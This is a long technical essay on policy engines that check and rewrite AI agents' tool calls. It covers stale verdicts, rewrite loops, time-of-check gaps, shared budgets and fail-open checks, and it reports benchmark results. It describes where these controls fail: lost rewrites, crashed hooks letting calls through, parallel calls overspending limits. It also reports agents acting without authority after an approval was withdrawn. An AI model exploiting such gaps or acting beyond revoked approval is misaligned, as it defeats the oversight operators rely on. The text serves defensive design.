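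The first row shows a stale allow. Rule D found no outside address because the call contained only the alias "finance-team", but expanding the alias then added an outside address. The second row shows a stale denial, because the number that caused it was then removed. In the last row, the verdict is stale but happens to be correct, and the email would leak the number if somebody switched the mask off.

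Suppose the auditor's firm is not an approved partner. If Rule R runs before the expansion, it allows the email, and that allow is stale too. If it runs afterwards, it denies the email, and the denial has to stand after the mask is applied, because hiding a number in the body doesn't change who receives the email. An engine that cleared every denial after a successful fix would send the masked summary to a firm that Rule R excludes.

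### Which verdicts a change affects

An engine can identify which verdicts to recheck by comparing what each rule read with what each transform changed. The test below is derived from how rules work, not taken from a product or a standard.

Let reads(r) be the set of fields that rule r looked at to reach its verdict, and let writes(t) be the set of fields whose values transform t changed. The verdict needs re-evaluation if the two sets overlap:

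writes(t) ∩ reads(r) ≠ ∅

If a fix changes none of the fields that a rule read, running the rule again would give the same verdict. The first field the rule's code reads has the same value as before, so the code takes the same branch and reads the same next field, and so on until it reaches the same result. This holds as long as the rule always gives the same answer to the same input and no outside facts have changed.

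| Transform | Field it writes | Rule D (reads recipients and body) | Rule R (reads recipients and partner list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the alias | Recipients | Run again | Run again |
| Mask the number | Body | Run again | Keep the verdict |

An overlap means only that the verdict could change. If the mask hides a phone number but leaves the account number, Rule D runs again and still denies the email.

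The engine should record the fields a rule actually read, which may be fewer than those it could have read. If Rule D checks the recipients first and stops when it finds no outsider, it never reads the body. Masking the body then doesn't require a second run, but expanding the recipients does. Checking whether a field exists also counts as reading it. If a rule checks for a `bcc` field and finds none, a transform that later adds one has to trigger a re-run.

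The fields a transform writes are easier to find, because the engine can compare the call before and after. In Microsoft's email tutorial, the engine doesn't need this comparison because the transform names the field to replace, `$policy_target.body`. Agent Tool recommends keeping rewrite records, which also list the changed fields.

The comparison should cover the whole snapshot, not just the tool's arguments. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a gateway in which custom code, called the request interceptor, replaces the caller's access token with credentials limited to one tenant (one customer's share of the system) and adds further context. The policy engine then evaluates the transformed request using Cedar. This order is sensible because a rule about who is acting could depend on either change.

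#### When the engine doesn't know what a rule read

The test fails if a rule reads a field that it doesn't declare. Suppose Rule D declares only the body but also reads the recipients. When the expansion changes the recipients, the engine finds no overlap and keeps the old allow, and the auditor receives the account number. Declaring too many fields is a much smaller mistake, since it only causes unnecessary re-runs. An engine should therefore treat a rule that doesn't declare its reads as reading every field, and run it again after any change.

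Many real checks fall into this group. A hook in Anthropic's Claude Code receives the tool's complete input and may be a shell script, a web service or a prompt to a language model. Claude Code has no record of which fields a script used. With a language model, any word in the email could influence the answer, so separating the input into fields means little.

When rules are written in ordinary code, rerunning them all is often the simplest choice. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) estimates that checking tens to low hundreds of policies at each step adds little time compared with running the language model. The read and write test is more useful when a check calls a model or interrupts a person.

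A designer can also prevent the overlap. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary between agents and tools that first decides whether a call may proceed and then "shapes" it, for example by removing a field. Its formal model forbids the filters on a query from depending on a field that shaping changes. Shaping therefore can't make the filters out of date, but policy authors have less freedom in what they write.

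### A loop that keeps verdicts current

The following pseudocode puts the test to work. It is an illustration, not the code of an existing engine.

```
decide(call):
    changed = all fields
    repeat at most LIMIT times:
        for each rule r:
            if r has no verdict, or reads[r] overlaps changed:
                verdict[r], reads[r] = evaluate(r, call)

        t = first transform that would change the call,
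            given the current verdicts
        if there is no such t:
            return strictest(verdict), call

        new_call = t(call)
        changed  = fields that differ between call and new_call
        call     = new_call

    return deny, "the call did not settle"
```

A transform may depend on the current verdicts because a remediation often runs only after a denial. If no transform depended on them, the engine could finish all rewriting first and then judge the call once.

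Suppose the masking layer acts only when Rule D has denied the email, and the auditor's firm is an approved partner. The loop then takes three rounds:

| Round | Version judged | Rule D | Rule R | Change made next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alias, full number | Allow | Allow | Expand the alias |
| 2 | Addresses, full number | Deny | Allow | Mask the number |
| 3 | Addresses, masked number | Allow (run again) | Allow (kept) | None |

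The engine combines only the verdicts from the last row and sends the masked email. If the firm were not an approved partner, Rule R would deny the email in round 2. The mask doesn't change the recipients, so that denial would still stand in round 3 and the engine would block the email.

When the loop returns a call, each verdict is the one its rule would give on that exact version. The strictest verdict still wins, but the engine no longer counts verdicts on versions that won't run. The legal department can still rely on its own rule, Rule D, because that rule has allowed every email that goes out and no other layer has overruled it.

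The engine should wait until the loop has settled before asking for human approval. A person who approved the email in round 2 would have approved the unmasked text, and the engine would have to ask again one round later. If the final verdict is "escalate", the reviewer should receive the version that the loop returned.

### Rewrites that never settle

Two transforms can undo each other forever. Suppose one layer expands mailing lists into addresses, while another shortens long recipient fields by replacing any group of addresses that matches a mailing list with the list's name. The first layer turns "finance-team" into addresses, the second turns them back into "finance-team", and the first then expands the name again. Each layer is reasonable on its own, and running it twice in a row changes nothing the second time.

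The pseudocode applies one transform per round because of cases like this. An engine that ran both layers in a single pass, and compared the call only before and after that pass, would find "finance-team" both times. It would then treat the call as settled, although Rules D and R had never run on the actual addresses.

An engine can detect a cycle by storing a digest of each version of the call and stopping when one repeats. It still needs a limit for calls that keep growing without repeating, such as the email whose disclaimer and signature layers take turns adding text. When the engine reaches the limit, it should deny the call, because no rule has checked the latest version, and log which transforms were still making changes.

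The loop is certain to end if every transform lowers the same count and that count can't go below zero. For the finance email, the count could be the number of unexpanded aliases plus the number of unmasked account numbers. Expanding an alias or masking a number lowers this total, provided that neither step adds new aliases or unmasked numbers. A mailing list inside another list needs a more careful count, and no count works for a list that contains itself.

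An engine can also guarantee that the loop ends by ordering the transforms suitably. Suppose each transform has nothing left to change after one run, and no later transform writes a field that an earlier one reads or writes. Then no transform runs more than once, so a loop with k transforms settles within k + 1 rounds. A transform that responds to a denial counts as reading everything the denying rule read. The expansion and the mask meet these conditions, which is why the email needs three rounds. Both results are derived for the loop above.

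Millstone and colleagues avoid the problem for masks by running them in a fixed order and requiring replacement text that can't trigger a later mask. Without that requirement, one mask could replace an account number with "customer ref", and a later mask that hides anything after the word "customer" would then hide "ref".

### Denials that a fix can and can't cure

Some denials should stand no matter how a fix changes the arguments. The same test can identify most of them, because a fix can affect a denial only if it changes an input the rule used.

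| What the rule reads | Example of a denial | Can editing the arguments cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The current arguments | An account number in an email to an outsider | Yes |
| The agent's identity | The agent's definition has changed since its registration | No |
| The purpose of the task | Using support records for marketing | No |
| The call as the model first wrote it | An attempt to send account numbers to a stranger | No |
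| Where the data came from | An email based on a confidential file | Only if the record of its origin changes too |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also checks identity at a separate time. Its engine checks every policy that depends only on the agent when somebody registers or re-registers that agent. Before any task begins, the engine rejects an agent that has no documentation, has an altered definition or is scheduled outside permitted hours. At that stage there is no tool call for a masking layer to repair.

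Rules about origin are harder to classify. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an engine that records how data moved through an agent's work. In its running example, the engine blocks an email to an outside address because the record traces the message back to two earlier steps. Masking a number in the text would not change that record, so the denial would stand. This is often right, since a paraphrase of a confidential plan may contain nothing that masking would remove. But the engine would also block a message from which a reliable layer had removed everything confidential, unless the policy let that layer update the record.

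The engine has to check rules about what the agent attempted against the original call, which it can keep in the snapshot beside the rewritten one. No transform can change that copy, so denials under these rules still apply after a rewrite. Agent Tool's draft supports this by forbidding hooks from altering the model's input in place.

Policy authors therefore don't have to label every denial by hand, as long as they make each rule read the right version of the call and the engine stops transforms from editing the agent's identity, the stated purpose or the original call. A step that replaces credentials, like the one in Amazon's gateway, should finish before any rule runs and should not be available as a remediation.

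A rule on attempts protects against a hijacked agent only if someone has thought to write one. The engine could also count cured denials and escalate the next call once a session has had several.

#### Removing the data without a denial

In Millstone and colleagues' design, shaping cannot reverse a denial. The gate, their name for the step that allows, holds or denies a call, evaluates the original arguments, and a denied call has no shaped version. A policy author who wants the safe part of a message to go through has to write the restriction as a removal instead of a denial. In the finance example, Rule D would become an instruction to remove account numbers from outside emails.

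This avoids stale denials, but it works only when the author knows in advance that removing the data is enough. The prototype's rules for changing what an agent writes are also narrow. The prototype can apply lists of fields that an agent may write, but its code for dropping a field or lowering an amount can't run with the schemas included.

The researchers, who work at the software company Redpanda Data, tested the prototype with four models on simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, the share of trials in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through, fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The agents also completed less of what users asked for (60.9%, down from 79.1%), but the rate at which they completed permitted work without a leak rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 35.2). These results support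 using an outside boundary that can remove data, but the test had no version that judged calls after shaping, so it can't show which order is better.

### Stopping at the first denial

An engine that stops at the first denial saves time, but it may stop before the layer that would have fixed the call. Mistral's *Hooks* documents that the first denial ends the hook sequence in Vibe Code CLI, the company's coding agent. A masking hook placed after Rule D therefore never runs.

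According to Mistral, a rewrite replaces all the arguments, and the software checks the new ones against the tool's schema. The permission prompt shows the rewritten arguments, the tool runs with them, and they appear in the model's history afterwards. Mistral states that each hook receives the model's raw arguments, but also that rewrites build on one another from left to right, so which version a later hook receives needs testing. If it receives the raw version, putting the mask first would not help Rule D.

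OpenClaw is an agent platform with plugins. Its *Tool call policy hooks* states explicitly that each handler receives a separate copy of the original call, without any earlier rewrites, and that the last rewrite takes effect. Putting the masking handler first therefore doesn't prevent a stale denial. As in Claude Code, the safest arrangement is probably to expand, mask and check the email in one place.

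OpenClaw protects its approvals better because the first request for approval freezes the arguments chosen up to that point. Later handlers can block the call but can't change it. They still check the original call, though, so one of them might block an email because of a number that is already masked in the approved version.

Running the checks at the same time doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI notes that its coding agent Codex starts all matching hooks concurrently, so a hook may also deny a call based on the unmasked text.

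Some systems rewrite a call after deciding whether to allow it. In the default order of agentgateway, a proxy for traffic between agents and tools, authorization is the fifth and sixth steps, while external processing and transformation are the ninth and tenth. These later steps can change a call that has already been authorized, so the approval may no longer be valid. An administrator can move some filters to an earlier phase. In *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a rewrite by the third of four checking stages ends the process, just as a denial does, so the fourth stage never checks the rewritten action.

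Stopping early still makes sense for denials that no fix can change. An engine can first run the rules about the agent's identity, the tool and the original call, and stop if any of them denies the call. It can then run the transforms and the rules about content. A ban on the whole tool would block the finance email immediately, but the engine would check Rule D only after applying the mask.

### Runbooks that repair and resume a call

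Airia (2026) announced a commercial product of this kind on August 13, in which a policy engine flags a tool call and starts a runbook before the call completes. A runbook is a prepared sequence of steps for handling a security problem, and companies normally start one after an incident. The customer defines the steps and can include if-then-else conditions. The runbook returns a verdict, and the system resumes the call, blocks it or escalates it for review.

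Airia's chief executive, Kevin Kiley, says the purpose is to gather information and confirm that "the system is in a safe state" before the action goes through. This account comes from a press release, which includes no measurements or worked example. It also doesn't specify whether the engine rechecks the customer's other rules before it resumes the call.

That omission matters for the finance email. Suppose Rule D flags the message, and the runbook masks the number and returns "resume". If "resume" means that the call goes back through the policy engine, Rule R can still stop it. If it means that the tool runs, the runbook's decision has in effect replaced Rule R's as well. A customer could find out which meaning applies by setting up two rules that both block a harmless test call, letting the runbook fix the problem for one rule, and checking whether the other still blocks the call.

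### Fixes that never reach the tool

Even a correct loop is useless if the tool runs a different version of the call from the one the loop returned. Several bug reports from 2026 and undated forum threads describe software that accepted a rewrite and then dropped it.

In *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a support thread for the coding program Cursor, a reply from the company confirms that Cursor ignored a hook's corrected file content and wrote the original text. If such a hook had removed a password and a rule had approved the cleaned file, the approval would have been correct for the cleaned version, but Cursor would still have written the password to disk. The reply suggests a second hook that cleans the file after the write, though this leaves the original on disk for a moment. The first hook can avoid this by refusing the write and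 asking the agent to submit corrected content.

A user of Google's Antigravity CLI reports a related fault in *PreToolHookResult overwrite is broken under toolPermission=request-review*. A hook replaced the command `git status` with `rtk git status`, but the permission prompt showed the original command, and the software discarded the replacement. The user asks that the software either show the new command in the prompt or skip the prompt because a trusted hook has already decided. Showing the new command is safer, since a hook that shortens a command's output doesn't check whether the command should run. For now, the user has the hook deny the original command and name the replacement, so the model has to make an extra attempt.

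*Exit 3 updatedInput mutations silently dropped in permissive Claude Code Bash modes* (2026) describes the same kind of loss in Claude Code. According to this April report, the original command ran when a hook supplied a rewrite without a verdict and the session showed no permission prompt. Both this report and the Antigravity one come from users of rtk, a tool that shortens command output, so the lost rewrites were not security fixes. But a mask that used the same mechanism could presumably be lost too.

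Changes after approval have caused security flaws too. GitLab and OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, each list a fault in older versions of OpenClaw in which the command that ran could differ from what the approval covered.

These cases show why an engine needs the digest comparison just before execution, which would catch a mask that was lost earlier. They don't show how often such faults occur, and none involves a conflict between two company rules.

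### What the log has to keep

A cured denial can reasonably be mistaken for an enforcement failure in a short log, where it appears as "Rule D: deny" followed by "email sent". Patchwork, a policy tool for Claude Code, did have such a failure. It evaluated its rules correctly but never stopped the actions, so its log recorded them as "denied" and then "completed". The project advises users to check old logs for denials that had no effect.

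The log should keep every verdict with the version of the call it applied to. For the finance email, it would show that Rule D denied version 2, the mask produced version 3, and Rule D allowed version 3. Keeping only the final verdict would remove the apparent contradiction, but it would also hide the agent's attempt to send an account number to an outsider. The log should also record which fields each rule read, so that an investigator can check why the engine kept Rule R's verdict. *OpenAgentFlow* links each decision to its rule, stage and supporting evidence, which covers much of this information.

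The outcome needs its own entry. *PolicyGuard* distinguishes between counting all attempted changes, including blocked ones, and counting only those that ran. Mixing the two gives wrong violation rates. A company that counted Rule D's denial in round 2 as a blocked email would report one leak prevented and no email sent, even though the auditor had received the masked summary.

The final arguments should come from the enforcement point. In the April report about Claude Code, the session record contained only the model's original command, so the user had to infer from the format of the output which version had run. According to Google's *Hooks reference*, a Gemini CLI hook that runs after the tool receives "the original arguments", so an audit log built from that hook would apparently miss an earlier rewrite. The corresponding hook in Mistral's Vibe Code CLI receives the rewritten arguments,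 which makes it a better basis for a record of what the auditor received, but the company still needs the model's original text to investigate the attempt.

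## When the world changes between the check and the action

The finance email can reach the tool unchanged after the engine checks it and still break a rule. Suppose Rule R allows the email at 14:00 because the auditor's firm is an approved partner, and a manager then takes twenty minutes to review it. At 14:10 the purchasing team removes the firm from the partner list. The arguments haven't changed, so their digest still matches, but the email would now go to a firm that Rule R excludes.

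Running Rule R again just before the tool acts would catch this, but it would miss a removal between the second check and when the email is sent. This gap is a small risk when the list is edited only occasionally. The risk is much larger when several calls draw on one budget, because those calls often arrive together.

### Time of check and time of use

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its classic form in Unix-style file systems. A program checks that a file is safe to use and then opens it by name, but by then the name may point to a different file. Operating systems offer two main remedies. A program can hold on to the file itself instead of its name, or it can check and open the file in a single operation.

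Conditions can also change while access is in progress. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu addressed this problem in the early 2000s with a model called usage control. Traditional access control decides once, before access begins, whereas usage control lets a system keep evaluating the rule during use and withdraw access when a condition no longer holds. Use can also change the facts that the rule depends on, as when each rental reduces a customer's prepaid balance or each purchase reduces what remains of a shared spending limit.

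Continuing authorization suits long tool calls that the system can interrupt, such as a large file transfer. An email or a payment takes effect almost at once, so the last useful check comes just before it is sent.

A simple model shows what a late check gains. If a fact changes at random, λ times per second on average, the chance of at least one change in a gap of g seconds is

1 − e^(−λg)

For a fact that changes once an hour on average, this gives:

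| Gap between check and action | Chance of a change |
|---|---|
| One hour, while a person reviews the call | 63% |
| 10 seconds, while a model plans | 0.28% |
| 0.13 seconds, between a final check and the action | 0.004% |

The formula assumes that changes are unrelated to the timing of the call. An attacker can break that assumption, and so can an agent that makes two related calls at the same time.

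### How often agents act on outdated facts

Researchers had done little work on this problem by mid-2026. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveyed 39 papers on the boundary between an agent's decisions and the machine it runs on, and only two dealt mainly with time-of-check gaps. Rashidi treats these gaps as one case of a wider fault, in which "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Software that checks a tool's description only when it first connects has the same fault, yet the papers on the two problems don't cite each other.

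#### *Mind the Gap*

One of the two papers, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), studies agents in general. Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 agent tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments, keeping the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls. They labeled 56 of the 66 vulnerable, meaning that an early call in the task's correct sequence reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it staying the same. A badly timed change could spoil these tasks, but the label doesn't mean that anyone made such a change.

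They then tried three defenses, using GPT-4o as the agent's main model:

| Defense | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of 66 |
| State integrity monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor halts a call that would complete such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own |
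| Tool fusing | Runs a risky pair as one tool, with no model step in between | Average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three defenses in place, the share of executed trajectories (complete runs of a task) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong link the rewritten prompts to the drop in vulnerable trajectories, and tool fusing to the shorter gap.

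The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. It probably counts only the trajectories that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, the number fell from about eight tasks to five, and the count leaves out most of the vulnerable trajectories. That would be weak evidence for prompt rewriting, which removed only two vulnerable plans when tested alone.

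The shorter gap is a more convincing result, but another program can still change the calendar in those 0.08 seconds. Fusing two tools also prevents the model from reading the first result before the second tool runs, so it presumably can't help when the model needs that result to decide what to do.

#### Browser agents

In the other paper in Rashidi's count, Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. While the agent was planning, the layout shifted, a price or stock level changed, or a time limit ran out. All ten agents acted on outdated information in at least some cases. The three that select page elements directly, instead of clicking at screen coordinates, coped with the layout changes but failed every case with changed data or a time limit.

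The defense in Jiang and colleagues' study records page changes while the model plans, then checks the record immediately before each action. If anything relevant has changed, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. The one agent that received this defense had shown the fault in all 14 cases. With the defense, the fault did not occur in any of ten runs of each case. A warning in the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

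This is good evidence that a late recheck works against ordinary page changes. However, the score measures only how many faults were prevented, so it doesn't show whether the agent finished its tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing advertisements can set off the monitor when nothing important on the page has changed, and an agent on such a page might stop often.

### Where the engine gets its facts

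Rechecking helps only if the second check uses newer data than the first. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification stores nothing between evaluations, so any copy of the engine can evaluate any call, but the host must keep the running totals and reread the partner list before each check. If the host reuses the 14:00 snapshot at 14:20, Rule R will allow the email a second time.

#### Sapien

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes an engine that keeps its own record of the agent's work. A language model first writes a policy for one task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls with conditions on their arguments. For example, if the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions.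 It may then pay only someone listed as a sender in last week's entries, and only an amount listed there.

Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted steps, and uses two functions to move through it:

1. Before a tool runs, `can_advance` tests whether the call fits a permitted step from the current state. It changes nothing.
2. After the tool returns, `advance` stores the result and moves to the next state.

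To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy still permitted the attack. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62 to 85%, about twice as many as a plain list of allowed tools did. Agents with Sapien's policies completed nearly as many tasks as agents with no policy.

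These results concern what the agent has done and read, not what is true now. Sapien compares the refund with the transaction list as the tool returned it. If the bank then reverses the original payment, the stored list stays the same and the refund still passes.

The two functions can also fail to enforce the policy when calls run in parallel. Suppose the policy permits one payment and the model proposes two at once. If the runtime calls `can_advance` for both before either tool returns, both are checked against the same state and both pass. This follows from the interface's design, though nobody has reported it as a fault. A runtime that finishes each call before checking the next would avoid the problem.

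#### NOMOS

A policy engine can also go wrong by accepting the agent's own account of events. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into rules for a gate that stores facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, the gate doesn't store that as a fact. A confirmation from the user covers one attempt at a change, so a retry after a failure needs a new confirmation.

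When a fact is missing from the store, the outcome depends on how the rule is written. A rule that requires a confirmation blocks the call until the store contains one, but a rule that forbids changes to basic economy tickets lets the call through if the store has no record of the ticket type. Yu and colleagues' compiler therefore favors requirements over prohibitions for confirmations and authorizations.

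The gate cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the tested policy clauses from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. These results support restricting where facts come from, but they are little evidence about how old those facts may be. A tool result from ten minutes ago is still genuine, but the booking it describes may have changed since. For important actions, the runtime could read the record again just before the gate decides.

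### Two refunds and one limit

Suppose a company's customer-service agents may issue at most $1,000 in refunds per day. They have issued $700 when a model proposes two more refunds in one turn, refund A for $200 and refund B for $250. Either alone would stay within the limit, but together they would bring the total to $1,150.

| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Total issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 700 + 200 = 900, allow | | $700 |
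| 2 | | Check: 700 + 250 = 950, allow | $700 |
| 3 | Recheck: 900, allow | | $700 |
| 4 | | Recheck: 950, allow | $700 |
| 5 | Money goes out | | $900 |
| 6 | | Money goes out | $1,150 |

Both rechecks read the current total, but they don't prevent the overspend because neither refund has changed that total yet. B's recheck would help only if it happened to run after A's payment. A runtime that checks every call in a batch before executing any of them, as in Agentao's pseudocode, never updates the total between the two checks.

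Serial execution is the simplest fix. The runtime checks and pays refund A before it checks refund B, so B's check starts from $900 and fails. This is easy inside one agent, but if agents on other servers share the limit, they all have to use the same queue, and every refund waits for the one ahead of it.

A reservation avoids the wait by setting money aside when the engine allows a call. Let L be the limit, S the amount already issued, R the amount reserved and x the new refund. The engine allows the refund only if

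S + R + x ≤ L

and adds x to R in the same indivisible step. For refund A, 700 + 0 + 200 = 900, so the engine allows it and R becomes 200. For refund B, 700 + 200 + 250 = 1,150, so the engine denies it. The payments themselves can then run in parallel.

When a payment succeeds, the engine moves x from R to S, and when it fails, the engine subtracts x from R. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation has to stay until somebody settles it, because releasing the money could allow a second overspend. However, a refund that reserves money and later fails may have blocked another that would have fitted within the limit.

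*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* reports a larger test of the same problem, with 256 concurrent operations on a budget that had room for 50 transfers. When the check was separate from the transfer, about 80 transfers went through. Using Cedar for the check made no real difference, because Cedar can evaluate the rule correctly each time and still allow too many transfers if the total it receives is out of date. Running every operation through a single queue allowed exactly 50 transfers. The paper's own system, MasuGate, also allowed exactly 50, but it coordinates only the calls that share a budget.

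### Putting the check inside the write

If the refund total is in a database, one statement can both check the limit and count the refund against it:

```
UPDATE refund_budget
SET issued = issued + 250
WHERE day = '2026-10-07'
  AND issued + 250 <= 1000;
```

This is a conditional write. The database checks the condition and, if it holds, makes the change in the same operation, so no other write to the same row can happen in between. If refund A has already raised the total to $900, the statement changes nothing and the tool refuses refund B. When an outside bank makes the payment, the same statement can reserve the amount first.

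*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared rechecks with conditional writes on a PostgreSQL database. The sixteen operations included restarting a job, deleting a file and granting a role. The recheck method read the record, checked it and then wrote to it in a separate step.

| Method | Unsafe writes when a change always hits the gap | Highest rate reported with randomly timed changes |
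|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| Recheck, then write | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Conditional write on the safety conditions | 0% | 0% |

The two columns come from different mixes of harmless and harmful changes, so only figures within the same column are comparable. In the forced test, the 45.5% appears to be all the harmful cases, which would mean the recheck prevented none of them. With random timing, it prevented almost all of them. The benefit of a recheck therefore depends mostly on whether changes tend to arrive in the final instant before the action. Such changes would be rare for a partner list but common for parallel refunds.

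#### Choosing the condition

Databases often give each record a version number that rises with every edit. A tool can refuse to write if the version has changed since the agent read the record, and web services and Kubernetes already support this. However, harmless edits, such as adding a note to a customer's file, also change the version. In the forced test, Zheng and colleagues found that a version check blocked 80% of harmless changes, while a check of the actual safety conditions blocked none. The agents safely completed 38.1% of attempts with the version check and 74.4% with the safety-condition check.

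Checking conditions catches only the dangers that the written conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five further dangers that their conditions didn't cover, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped the three that altered the record itself but missed the two in other tables, such as a job that had just started using a file the agent was about to delete.

Adding that second table to the condition wasn't enough either. If the job was still saving its reference when the deletion began, the database could check the table as it stood before the save. The deletion went through in all 100 such trials. These deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock before doing anything. A tool's developer therefore has to involve every program that can change the relevant facts, which may be hard in a large company.

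The version number should come from the runtime, not from the model. When Zheng and colleagues compared the record with the number the model had copied into its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. When they used the number saved by the runtime, none did. Phi-4-mini, a small model, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version.

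A blocked agent may try again even when no retry is safe. In such cases, four small models retried 48.2% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when the message gave the failed condition and its current value.

### When the facts belong to another system

A conditional write can only check facts stored where the action happens, but often one service stores approvals and another carries out the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release. The owner then withdraws the only approval. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a version check passes and the release goes out.

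Santos-Grueiro tested this with three models running in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A publishing service that checked only the software and its destination published all twelve releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn. A service that also checked the approval at the time of publication published none. The instructions named a separately approved test site as a fallback. When the agents received no notice of a withdrawal, they used this site in eleven of twelve cases.

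Agents can't be relied on to do the recheck themselves. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, five models mostly acted without authority when nobody told them of a change, even if they had a tool that would have revealed it. Telling them promptly prevented nearly all such actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation similar to the one for refunds for cases where separate services handle the approval and the action. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact action, and the service that performs the action uses up the permit in the same transaction as the write. If the owner withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the action can presumably still happen until the permit expires, unless the approval service can revoke it.

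A policy engine also has to check related facts together, because each can be current on its own when the action isn't approved. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 is still valid but covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket is now at version 8, and the owner has withdrawn approval 4, the only one for that version. The approval and the version number would each pass a separate check, although no valid approval covers version 8. The approval therefore has to record the version it was given for.

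The finance email has a similar problem, because a mail server can't check the company's partner list as part of sending a message. The company could make its email tool lock the auditor's entry in the list, run Rule R, hand the message to the mail server and release the lock. The purchasing team's edit would then wait until the message had gone, usually for a fraction of a second, though a stalled mail server could delay it longer. For a list that changes a few times a month, a fresh check just before sending is probably enough without the lock.

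## When the check fails, or gives a different answer the second time

A check can crash, time out or lose its connection, and each extra run adds another chance of failure. In the loop that expands the mailing list and masks the account number, the engine evaluates Rule D three times and Rule R twice. If each evaluation independently fails once in 1,000 runs, at least one evaluation will fail for about 0.5% of emails. A language model used as a judge may also allow a call on one run and deny the identical call on the next.

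### When a check breaks

According to Microsoft, its Agent Control Specification (ACS) fails closed, meaning that a runtime failure returns a denial and applies no transform. The recorded reason starts with `runtime_error:`, a prefix that policies may not use, so log readers can distinguish a denial caused by a runtime failure from one issued by a policy.

Claude Code mostly fails open. If a hook's script crashes or doesn't exist, the tool call normally continues to the remaining permission checks. Anthropic warns that exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, normally doesn't block the call. Most hooks time out after 600 seconds by default, so a hook that hangs can delay a call for ten minutes and then let it continue without a decision from the hook.

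Developers can set `onFailure` to "block" on hooks that run a command or send a request to a web address, so that a crash, a timeout or invalid output stops the tool call. Without this setting, the outcome can depend on whether unrelated software is installed. On Windows, some hook failures block the tool call if the computer doesn't have Git Bash, a program for running shell commands, but let it continue if Git Bash is installed.

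Vercel, a web hosting company, makes a toolkit for AI applications called the AI SDK. Vercel's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes an adapter that connects the toolkit to Open Policy Agent. The adapter denies a call if the policy server is unreachable, but allows a call that matches no rule. A spelling mistake can therefore let through a call that an outage would have blocked. If a policy author writes `send_mail` in a rule meant to block `send_email`, the server works normally, but the rule never matches and the email goes out. Vercel suggests adding a default rule that denies unmatched calls.

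| System | When the check breaks | When no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| ACS | Deny, with no transform | Depends on the policy |
| Claude Code hooks | Usually continue to the other permission checks | Continue to the other permission checks |
| Vercel's adapter | Deny | Allow, unless the policy sets another default |
| Reddy and colleagues' gates | Log the error and allow | Allow |

Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in their gates would not block legitimate calls. This makes sense in their experiment, because without the gates, every well-formed call would have run. But failing open protects only against bugs that crash a gate. In their test on retail tasks, a gate with a coding error kept running and blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

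#### Choosing a failure rule

The choice depends on how common forbidden calls are and how much each mistake costs. Let b be the share of calls that are forbidden, H the cost of letting one through and h the cost of blocking a legitimate call. When a check breaks, failing closed has the lower expected cost if

b × H > (1 − b) × h

If 1% of calls are forbidden, blocking every call when the check fails is worthwhile only if letting a forbidden call through does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. Sending a customer's account number to an outsider is probably that harmful, but skipping a hook that only checks the style of a code comment probably isn't.

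The calculation assumes that checks break equally often on good and bad calls. That may be too optimistic, because code tends to crash on unusual input, which an attacker can supply on purpose. An email long enough to make a pattern search time out would get past a check that fails open.

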